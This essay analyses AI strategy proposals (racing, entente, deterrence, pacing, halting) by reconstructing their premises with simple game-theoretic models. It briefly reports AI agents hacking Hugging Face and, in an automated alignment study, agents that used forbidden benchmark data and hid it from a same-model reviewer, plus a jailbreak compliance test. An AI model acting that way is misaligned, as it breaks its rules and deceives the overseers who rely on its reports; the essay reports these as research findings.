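# The assumptions behind AI strategy proposals: racing, entente, deterrence, pacing and halting

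## Why one forecast supports opposite policies

AI strategy is the study of what governments and companies should do about AI systems far more capable than present ones. Several of its best-known proposals start from much the same forecast, that superintelligence may arrive within years. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at about the level of human experts. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, put AGI at around 2027 and superintelligence shortly after it. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think AI smarter than the smartest humans might come in the 2020s or 2030s.

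Events since then have given such forecasts some support. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had gone in only four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei's company sells such models, so he has a financial interest in the claim, and writing code is only one part of an AI researcher's work.

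People who accept the forecast have drawn at least five different policies from it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wants the United States government to lead a national project that reaches superintelligence before China does. Amodei has proposed an entente, a coalition of democracies that keeps the lead in AI over authoritarian states. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against critics. Proposals from 2026 call for pacing, in which the parties to an agreement slow the development of the most capable models without stopping it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Barnett and Scher work, is among those who want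 a halt, meaning an international ban on developing superintelligence until developers meet stated safety conditions.

### From the forecast to a policy

"Superintelligence may come within years" recommends neither racing nor restraint. To reach a policy, an argument has to add claims about what the technology will do, what rivals will do and which outcomes are worst:

forecast + further premises → policy

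An argument's premise set is all the claims that must hold for its conclusion to follow, including those the author relies on but doesn't state. Two premise sets can include the same forecast and lead to opposite policies without a mistake of logic in either.

Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* contains an argument for racing that runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence may come within years.
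2. A lead of a couple of years, perhaps even of months, would let one state overpower all the others.
3. An authoritarian state might use that power for conquest abroad and permanent rule at home.
4. No treaty would hold, because either side could too easily break away and race ahead.
5. So the United States and its allies must get there first.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes the other way in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025):

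1. Superintelligence may come within years.
2. The risk that such AI causes a catastrophe is already too high.
3. Protest and lobbying can win a pause.
4. So developers should stop building more capable models until it is safe to go on.

The two arguments differ at the second line, where Aschenbrenner considers what a rival could do with the technology and Elmore considers the danger it poses to everyone. Each camp also takes the other's worry into account. Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks and thinks a comfortable lead is the best protection against them. Barnett and Scher assume that China will notice and respond to an American bid for superintelligence, but they hold that it hardly matters who wins, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would cause extinction.

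Ajeya Cotra offers a rival explanation on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She writes that the disagreement over AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines", because many people who worry little expect AGI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. This plausibly explains why some people are alarmed and others aren't, but it explains much less about why people who all expect rapid change disagree about policy. Aschenbrenner, who favors racing, finds it plausible that only months will separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Barnett and Scher favor stopping, though they expect the same transition to take less than a decade and potentially far less.

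### The seven premises

Seven premises explain most of the disagreement among the five positions. The forecast becomes one of them once someone gives it a date and says what level of AI they expect by then. The level matters because, as Cotra observes, people with the shortest timelines (forecasts of when AI reaches a stated level) tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind.

Some policies depend more than others on when AGI is expected. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued against Aschenbrenner that ten more years would leave room for technical safety work and for building trust between countries, and would make desperate measures unnecessary. Later models have made much of his evidence about the weaknesses of AI in 2024 out of date, but his argument about what ten more years would allow does not depend on that evidence. Elmore claims that a pause, unlike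 many other proposals, makes sense over a wide range of dates. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats an early date as good news, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier now, which makes coordination easier than it will be later. It adds that AGI that comes early may come with a gentler transition.

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI moves from AGI to superintelligence, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It depends heavily on whether AI systems come to do AI research themselves, since each improvement would then help to produce the next. The rapid progress that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. Cotra finds both AGI and superintelligence hard to define, and suggests measuring how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology makes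 in one calendar year once AI can do all the thinking that scientists and engineers do. People who expect a fast takeoff think superhuman AI would need months at most to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Even what specialists call a slow takeoff would make the world unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* also distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities improve around the level of AGI, from impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects on the world grow. The gap between them could matter for strategy, because a state that is behind in AI has not yet lost anything if factories and weapons programmes are not yet using the leader's models. However, Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking alone might be decisive before any wide deployment.

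This raises the question of *whether a lead is decisive*. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to overpower all others, possibly including their nuclear deterrents. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of MAIM, Oscar Delaney points out that the gap in capabilities is what matters, since superintelligence has no finishing line at which a country one week behind is suddenly helpless. He also distinguishes being able to win from being able to win with negligible losses. A government could be certain of defeating a rival and still not try, for instance because a few surviving warheads might reach its cities. Showing that a lead would be decisive therefore does not show that the leader would use it, and an argument that relies on the second claim has to support it separately.

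Aligning an AI system means making it reliably do what its developers intend, and *alignment difficulty* is how hard this is to do with a very capable system. Barnett and Scher think the necessary research may take decades, though they grant that nobody knows exactly how hard the problem is. Building the first superintelligence is worth a great deal to its makers if it will obey them, but nothing otherwise.

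Alignment difficulty also interacts with *the size of the lead and what it can buy*. A lead is the time by which one country's or coalition's AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. Besides power over the rival, it gives the leader time, some of which the leader can spend on safety. Suppose the safety work requires a delay of *A* months and the lead is *L* months. Then the leader can finish the work and still be ahead only if

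*A* < *L*.

Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay during an intelligence explosion, and contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead. The delay is a quarter of the longer lead and three times the shorter one. If the work takes decades, as Barnett and Scher fear, no lead that anyone expects is long enough. The inequality also assumes that *L* stays fixed while the leader works. But Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal the key algorithms or the trained models from American companies with poor security, and such a theft could almost eliminate the lead overnight.

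Agreements depend on *reciprocity*, a rival's willingness to restrain itself if the other side does, and *verification*, the means of checking that each side is keeping its word. Either can fail without the other. A government may be willing to hold back but unable to prove it, and even perfect inspections will not restrain a government that has decided to race. The danger in both cases is breakout, a secret or sudden dash to superintelligence by a party to an agreement. Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI, probably in breach of its commitments. The other parties must be able to detect the attempt and respond within that time. For detection, Barnett and Scher suggest checks built into AI chips, international inspections and satellite imagery. Without such checks, Delaney notes, each side comes under pressure to defect first,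 even if neither prefers a race.

### Two questions about offence

The last premise is *the balance of offence and defence*, which covers two questions. One is whether a state can sabotage a rival's AI project. The other is whether AI helps attackers, such as people who make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, more than it helps defenders.

Delaney lists methods of sabotage that range from cyberattacks on data centres and hired criminals cutting fibre-optic cables to missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear detonations that would destroy electronics across a continent. Frontier AI currently depends on large concentrations of chips, which are relatively easy to hit. Building data centres underground or spreading training over many sites could make attacks much harder. Barnett and Scher expect that defensive technology will often fall short against attackers helped by AI, especially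 when they use biological weapons.

Whether AI projects are easy to sabotage and whether AI favours attackers are separate questions. Data centres might be easy to bomb even if AI-designed vaccines keep well ahead of AI-designed diseases, or impregnable even if any small group with a capable model could start a pandemic. If sabotage is easy, no state can count on finishing a race, and threats of sabotage are credible. If AI favours attackers, the urgent matter is who gets hold of capable models, whichever country leads. A policy that addresses one concern can make the other worse. Barnett and Scher note that deterrence by sabotage needs AI projects secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch them and strike, a combination that is difficult to achieve.

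The same prediction about sabotage can also support opposite policies. Aschenbrenner predicts in a footnote that states will have a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains an irreversible lead. He wants the government to guard American data centres physically and to win the race. Hendrycks and his co-authors base their deterrence scheme, MAIM, on the same incentive. Delaney writes that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, with security somewhat below the highest level, while people who favour an American race should want those data centres hardened in advance.

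### Reconstructing and testing an argument

Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, that it would then resort to sabotage, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He also separates two conclusions that some respondents had confused, namely that this is what will happen and that it would be the safest path. The second does not follow from the three claims. It also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment with and without a delay, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that America dominates. The other positions have the same gap, because the seven premises concern how the world works and a policy also requires a ranking of outcomes.

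Each premise in a reconstruction is marked as stated by the author, implied by what the author says, or needed for the conclusion but undefended. For example, an author might write that a long lead leaves time for safety research and conclude that racing is safe. The author states that the lead provides time and implies that researchers could finish the work in that time. The conclusion also requires the leader to stop and do the work while a rival is closing in. If the author gives no reason to expect this, the premise is needed but undefended.

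We can then test each argument by dropping its premises one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Dropping a premise means not assuming it, which is weaker than denying it. Without the premise that no treaty would hold, Aschenbrenner's argument still suggests that losing a race would be terrible, but it no longer shows that racing is better than an agreement. Most of Elmore's case stands without the assumption of short timelines, provided she is right that a pause makes sense on long ones too.

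An argument can be weak even if each of its premises looks plausible. Delaney gives his three claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25 percent, so he finds the predicted outcome unlikely. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and a low combined probability weakens only this argument for the conclusion, which might be true for some other reason.

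Reconstruction can also misrepresent people. Filling in a missing premise means guessing what the author would have said, and a charitable guess can be as wrong as a hostile one. Barnett and Scher, who sort the field into four scenarios, found earlier accounts often vague and concede that they "may have misrepresented others' positions". They drew their scenario of an American national project from both Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and premises that fit one need not fit the other. Aschenbrenner says that his main claim about a government AI project is descriptive, namely that it will happen whatever anyone thinks of it. Yet he also calls the project "necessary, indeed the only plausible, response" and argues that there is no other way. It is fair to read him as recommending a policy, but refuting that recommendation would not show that his prediction is wrong.

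## A US national project to reach superintelligence first

Before writing about strategy, Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. His case for a national project depends on that unsolved problem as much as on China. He forecasts AGI around 2027 and superintelligence soon after, and the rest of his argument concerns what a country could do with superintelligence while its rivals had none.

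### How a lead becomes decisive

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage that a lead in military technology can give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and at least as large as the American-led coalition's force. The coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

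Superintelligence, he argues, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If each calendar year brings *r* years of progress at the old pace, a lead of *L* years opens a gap in technology of

gap = *r* × *L*.

If a century of progress takes a decade, *r* is 10, and a lead of two or three years is equivalent to the 20- to 30-year lead that was enough to beat Iraq. A two-month lead is equivalent to only 20 months of weapons development, which would hardly decide a war. His argument for short leads therefore relies on superhuman hacking, which could shut down an enemy's forces before the leading country had built any new weapons.

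The calculation also assumes that factories can produce new weapons as fast as they are designed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites historical work on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has advanced slowly, so a country might design weapons decades ahead of its rival's and still have few of them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this limit but grants that many frictions could slow things down.

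Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones that sabotage warheads, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks such methods could be thwarted by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test either view in advance, but Aschenbrenner's argument needs the disarming strike to be almost complete.

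### Theft and treaties

He argued that China could stay in the race by building more than the United States and stealing what it could not invent. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip gave a third to a half as much performance for its price as an equivalent Nvidia chip. He thought China could afford this because making the chips is a small part of what a data centre costs. Electricity matters more, since he expects the largest cluster to need about 100 gigawatts. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

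The American advantage lies in algorithms, and Aschenbrenner thinks it could soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But a spy could pass on the essentials in an hour-long phone call. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such a project, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, the secure lead his plan relies on does not exist yet, and the project would have to create it.

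Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty draws on the history of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads. Neither could gain much by cheating, because even a crash programme would have left the other able to retaliate. He calls this a stable equilibrium. He argues that agreements become unstable if they leave the parties with very few weapons or if technology is changing fast, and he gives the Washington Naval Treaty, signed after the First World War, as an example. In his view, a ban on superintelligence would be unstable for both reasons, since everyone would start from zero and the first party to break out might win outright.

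This objection depends on the earlier claim that a lead of a few months is decisive, which would make it too risky for anyone to trust a treaty. If domination instead takes a lead of years, a cheater gains much less by racing ahead in secret, and the other parties have time to catch up once their verification detects the cheating.

### The Project and American policy

In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could keep such secrets from a determined state. Keeping them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and guarded data centres, and he thinks security alone justifies a government project. A single project could also decide to slow down for safety, whereas competing companies would first have to agree among themselves. The government might contract AI companies, as it does Boeing and Lockheed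 Martin, instead of nationalising them. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Five months after Aschenbrenner published, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar recommendation. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). Aschenbrenner's claims about military dominance, however, concern superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, without having developed it first. In that case, a crash programme to acquire AGI would have the wrong goal.

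Aschenbrenner predicted that the project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. As of early October 2026, nothing like it existed. Competing private companies still develop the leading American models. Rendall and colleagues describe an administration that seeks "global AI dominance" and wants to remove regulatory barriers to it, but has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that shared Aschenbrenner's view of China would be unlikely to allow those sales.

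He expected a frightening demonstration to change minds in Washington, perhaps an AI system that hacked critical infrastructure by itself. Something close to this happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. Yet in September President Trump said that all it took to rein in AI was a smart president. The forecast has been more accurate about money. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, counts the data-centre programme Stargate as a step toward the project, with yearly investment of roughly $100 billion. As a share of the economy, that is about what the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost at their peaks. But private companies run Stargate, and his main prediction was state control, which could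 still happen by 2028.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's case for racing as the safer course treats the lead as a budget. The leader can "cash in" part of it during the intelligence explosion, either by delaying the next step or by moving a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. It cannot spend the whole lead, however, because it also wants to dictate terms afterwards. If safety again requires a delay of *A* months out of a lead of *L* months, and dominance requires *D* months to remain, the plan works only if

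*A* + *D* ≤ *L*.

By his figures, a six-month delay would cut a two-year lead to 18 months. That is enough if a one-year lead is decisive but too little if a two-year lead is needed, and he names both as possibilities.

The budget makes a delay possible, but someone still has to order it. Aschenbrenner imagines officials considering a three-month delay because their alignment measurements look ambiguous. Intelligence reports then arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He is not confident that a government project would handle this well, but he thinks companies would do worse. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes the government cares about safety, while the present administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner could reply that the project will outlast any one administration, but he gives no reason to expect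 a more careful one.

How large *A* is depends on how alignment research goes. Aschenbrenner's chapter on superalignment calls the problem unsolved but solvable, and he expects automated researchers to do much of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested a limited version of this idea. In the study, AI agents running on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

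Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, posted the score where the other agents could see it, and began again. Rules barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model and from using any benchmark data. For each of three to five benchmarks, an evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

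closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 percent. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose their own methods, with up to eight hours for each. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a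 researcher $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck. The study excluded the 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs in which monitoring found cheating. Some agents used benchmark data and hid this from the automated reviewer. That reviewer ran on the same Claude model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

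These results suggest that automation could cut months of safety work to days for faults that a benchmark can measure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such faults, which they contrast with problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing AI on tasks that people cannot judge, or finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. Determining whether a superintelligence will stay loyal is one of these harder problems, and tests on small models with known faults cannot show that automated researchers would solve it.

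Automation might make the harder problems worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a programme in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. At some stage, the programme's research could look compelling but contain a critical error that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then wrongly believe they had succeeded. A government short of time would be especially vulnerable to this mistake, because it would be tempted to end the delay as soon as the results looked good.

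Racing may also shrink the time available for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. They also present the opposing view that safety researchers need capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would slow their work too. Aschenbrenner's plan tries to satisfy both sides by racing to the critical level and then waiting there, which works only if the developers recognise that level when they reach it.

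### The deal with China and the danger of a first strike

Aschenbrenner would offer China a settlement once it became clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects Beijing to agree because it would have no alternative, and hopes the offer would prevent a last-ditch attack. He thinks this agreement could hold where an earlier treaty would not, because American dominance would enforce it.

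But the promise is hard to believe, because once the United States had an overwhelming advantage, nothing would compel it to leave China alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible if a state cannot credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate others. Aschenbrenner's own footnote on the incentive to disable enemy clusters implies that China's best time to strike would be before the offer or soon after it.

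Katzke and Futerman build this into an objection from inside the argument for racing. They grant that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. A rival that sees itself losing then has reason to attack, unless one of three conditions holds:

- The rival has not grasped what superintelligence means. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
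- The United States has hidden its progress, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres and the energy they use.
- The rival thinks it may still win. This requires a close race, without the comfortable lead that was supposed to pay for safety.

They also cite a war game about advanced AI in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

The argument for this trap assumes that belief in superintelligence is all or nothing, and that assumption is its weak point. A government might believe in superintelligence enough to spend heavily on AI but still doubt it too much to risk nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues, though they oppose racing, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. They expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.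 They think an attack becomes much more likely once the rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner would pause for six months at that point, which would give China six more months to act.

### Is restraint better than winning?

Even without a war, a state would have to decide whether it preferred racing to mutual restraint. Both critical papers model this choice as a game between two states. The numbers in the game represent how much one state values each outcome, and only their order matters much.

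| Outcome for one state | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the racers' view | The same, after both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman call their version a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. If *p* is the chance that the other holds back, restraint is the better choice when

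10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so that *p* > 1/9.

With these payoffs, a state has reason to cooperate if it is just over 11 percent confident that its rival will too. This illustrates their claim that even very imperfect verification could make cooperation possible.

The argument depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman assign this a payoff of only 2 because they expect war, loss of control or tyranny at home to undo the gains, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their own example shows why that likelihood matters. If the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control could therefore accept the paper's account of the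 game's structure and still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. They argue that this view overstates the value of both states racing, because even with aligned AI, a race could lead to dangers such as nuclear war, misuse of AI by whoever controls it and a gradual transfer of power to machines. It also overstates the value of racing alone, because theft and sabotage may prevent the leader from gaining enough of an advantage to dominate. They conclude that once these values are corrected, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

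In the corrected table, however, a state that races never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. Restraint pays only if it changes what the rival does. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back if we do, and *s* the chance that it holds back if we race. Restraint is then the better choice when

3*q* > 1 + 2*s*.

If *q* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.2, restraint has an expected payoff of 2.4, compared with 1.4 for racing. If *q* is only 0.4, the expected payoff of restraint falls to 1.2, below that of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one state's choice influences the other's, since racing persuades rivals that they have to race too. Their case depends more on that influence than on the payoffs.

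Aschenbrenner could also say that their description of racing doesn't fit him. They define it as acting primarily for speed and refusing to limit oneself, while he wants to give up part of the lead for safety. This answers some of their objections, but he has to win the lead before he can give any of it up, and until then he accepts much the same risks as any other racer.

### Whether China is racing

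*Triple Risk* describes three dangers of a race: the United States could be overtaken, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that there is a race. They see no public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing.

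China's restraint in 2026 is compatible with Aschenbrenner's prediction that it would make an all-out effort once the importance of AGI became obvious. A secret programme might also look like restraint from outside. But if China would start such an effort partly in response to an American one, a US national project would help create the threat that justifies it.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share safety research. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. A national project could share its alignment methods for the same reason. It could do so without giving up the race, so this recommendation is easier to combine with Aschenbrenner's plan than the rest of their paper is.

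### Who would control the winner?

Aschenbrenner wants America to win the race to superintelligence because he fears permanent dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system able to overpower every other state could also overpower the rest of the American state, so the few people who control it could carry out a coup. They think a superintelligence compatible with democracy would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders. A secret race allows little of the time and public debate needed to design one.

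Aschenbrenner considers private development worse than a national project, since it might give a single chief executive the power to overthrow the government. He argues that for hundreds of years American institutions have restrained an army capable of seizing power, and one restraint he names is that generals refuse illegal orders. But he also warns that a dictator's robotic army could be perfectly obedient, so the dictator would no longer need to fear coups or uprisings. A robotic American army could also remove the restraint that generals provide, and he does not explain what would replace it.

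### The premises

Aschenbrenner's recommendation needs all of the following.

| Premise | Status | If we drop it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives around 2027 and superintelligence soon after | Stated | Ordinary regulation might be enough, as he allows for slower progress |
| A lead of months to a few years is decisive, even against nuclear powers | Stated | Losing the race is survivable, and treaties look less hopeless |
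| China will make an all-out effort and can keep up, partly by theft | Stated | The United States has less need to race, and may provoke a race by starting one |
| No treaty can hold until one side is clearly winning | Stated | An agreement might be safer than a race |
| A government project can stop theft and secure a lead of about two years | Implied | The safety budget disappears |
| Researchers can align superintelligence within the part of the lead that the US can spare | Undefended; he states only that the problem is solvable | Winning the race gives America a system it cannot control |
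| The leader will stop when the evidence is ambiguous | Undefended | The US never spends its lead on safety |
| China will not attack before it accepts a deal, and will believe American promises | Undefended; he admits the incentive to strike | The race may end in war |
| American institutions can restrain whoever commands superintelligence | Stated, with an argument from their past record | Victory abroad could end democracy at home |
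| American dominance is worth the added risk of war and loss of control | Implied | The other premises predict a race without recommending one |

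## A coalition of democracies that keeps the lead

Aschenbrenner's plan ends with one government in command of superintelligence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to hold the lead when powerful AI arrives, which he called an "entente strategy". Most of the essay is about what AI could do for health, poverty and science, and Amodei expects progress in health to come fairly naturally. He wants democracies to be ahead because he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, and because better propaganda and surveillance might well help autocrats.

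He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This level of capability lies somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

### The bargain and its name

The strategy has four steps:

1. The coalition secures its supply of chips, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
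2. It uses its AI to gain clear military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to a widening group of countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
4. Its remaining adversaries become so isolated that they do better to take the same bargain and stop competing.

Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He thinks even a temporary advantage might be enough if the coalition can make it durable.

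Amodei took the name "entente" from RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government. He explains in a footnote that it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper setting out roughly the same strategy, but RAND does not seem to have published a paper under that title. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), which RAND's Jason Matheny co-wrote, is similar in urging the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Slightly before Amodei's essay, O'Keefe (2024) proposed in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies lead in AI and use the lead to spread its benefits. Both he and Amodei refer to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 address committing the United States to promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

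RAND has also used "entente" for nearly the opposite of what Amodei means by it, an alliance against the rival. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about the arrival of AGI in which some participants worried more about safety than about falling behind China, and were willing to give up absolute advantage over China to reach an entente with it.

### What the offer asks of an autocracy

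Would an isolated adversary accept? Let *b* be what its rulers expect to gain from the coalition's benefits, *c* what they expect to lose by meeting its terms, and *v* the value to them of continuing to compete. They accept if

*b* − *c* > *v*.

Military superiority and the loss of allies lower *v*, and a generous offer raises *b*. But the coalition wants to promote democracy, which makes *c* very large for an autocrat. Amodei hopes that uncensored AI will help citizens undermine repressive governments. He imagines everyone carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Rulers who expect joining to lead to this would have to weigh cures for their people's diseases against staying in power.

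Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement would require less of China in this respect because it promises non-interference. Amodei moved partway towards this in June 2026, when he wrote that each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs. Members would still have to reject AI-powered repression. A mildly authoritarian state that does not depend on mass surveillance could probably accept that condition. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP), whose surveillance worries Amodei most, would find it much harder. With China, the strategy therefore relies mainly on coercion, and Amodei gives little reason to think that Beijing would yield rather than attack while it still could.

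Countries outside both camps may also be able to buy AI from Chinese companies. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and slightly inferior models across the developing world. A government that can buy AI this way has less need of what the coalition offers, even if the coalition's models are better.

### From a clear advantage to a safety buffer

Amodei returned to the strategy in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay on the dangers of AI. His company, Anthropic, then published *2028* (2026), a policy paper that contrasts a world where American AI is far ahead with one where China has almost caught up.

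| | Amodei, October 2024 | Amodei, January 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Gives no date in the case for the entente; expects many benefits 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | A decent chance of powerful AI in one to two years, and a very strong chance in the next few | Transformative AI by 2028 |
| Alignment risk | Plays no part in the case for the entente | Real and hard to address, but not inevitable | Says little about loss of control; criticises safety testing in Chinese labs |
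| Export controls | Block or delay access to chips and equipment | Perhaps the most important single measure | Close loopholes, including smuggling and the use of chips abroad |
| A close race | Seeks a clear advantage | Seeks a buffer of a few years, to build more carefully | Would discourage safety measures and regulation |

In Amodei's 2024 essay, the coalition needed its lead to set terms for the rest of the world. In his 2026 essay, he also wanted democracies to use part of that lead to build AI more carefully, much as Aschenbrenner would. He thought stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. But he argued that if a chip shortage held those countries back for a few years, democracies could slow down slightly and still win comfortably.

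Anthropic fears a neck-and-neck race for a related reason. If Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that safety practices are weaker in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) using a common jailbreak, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

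These results concern misuse by users. They give some reason to prefer that American companies reach each new capability first, but they don't show which country's developers would be more likely to keep control of a much more capable system.

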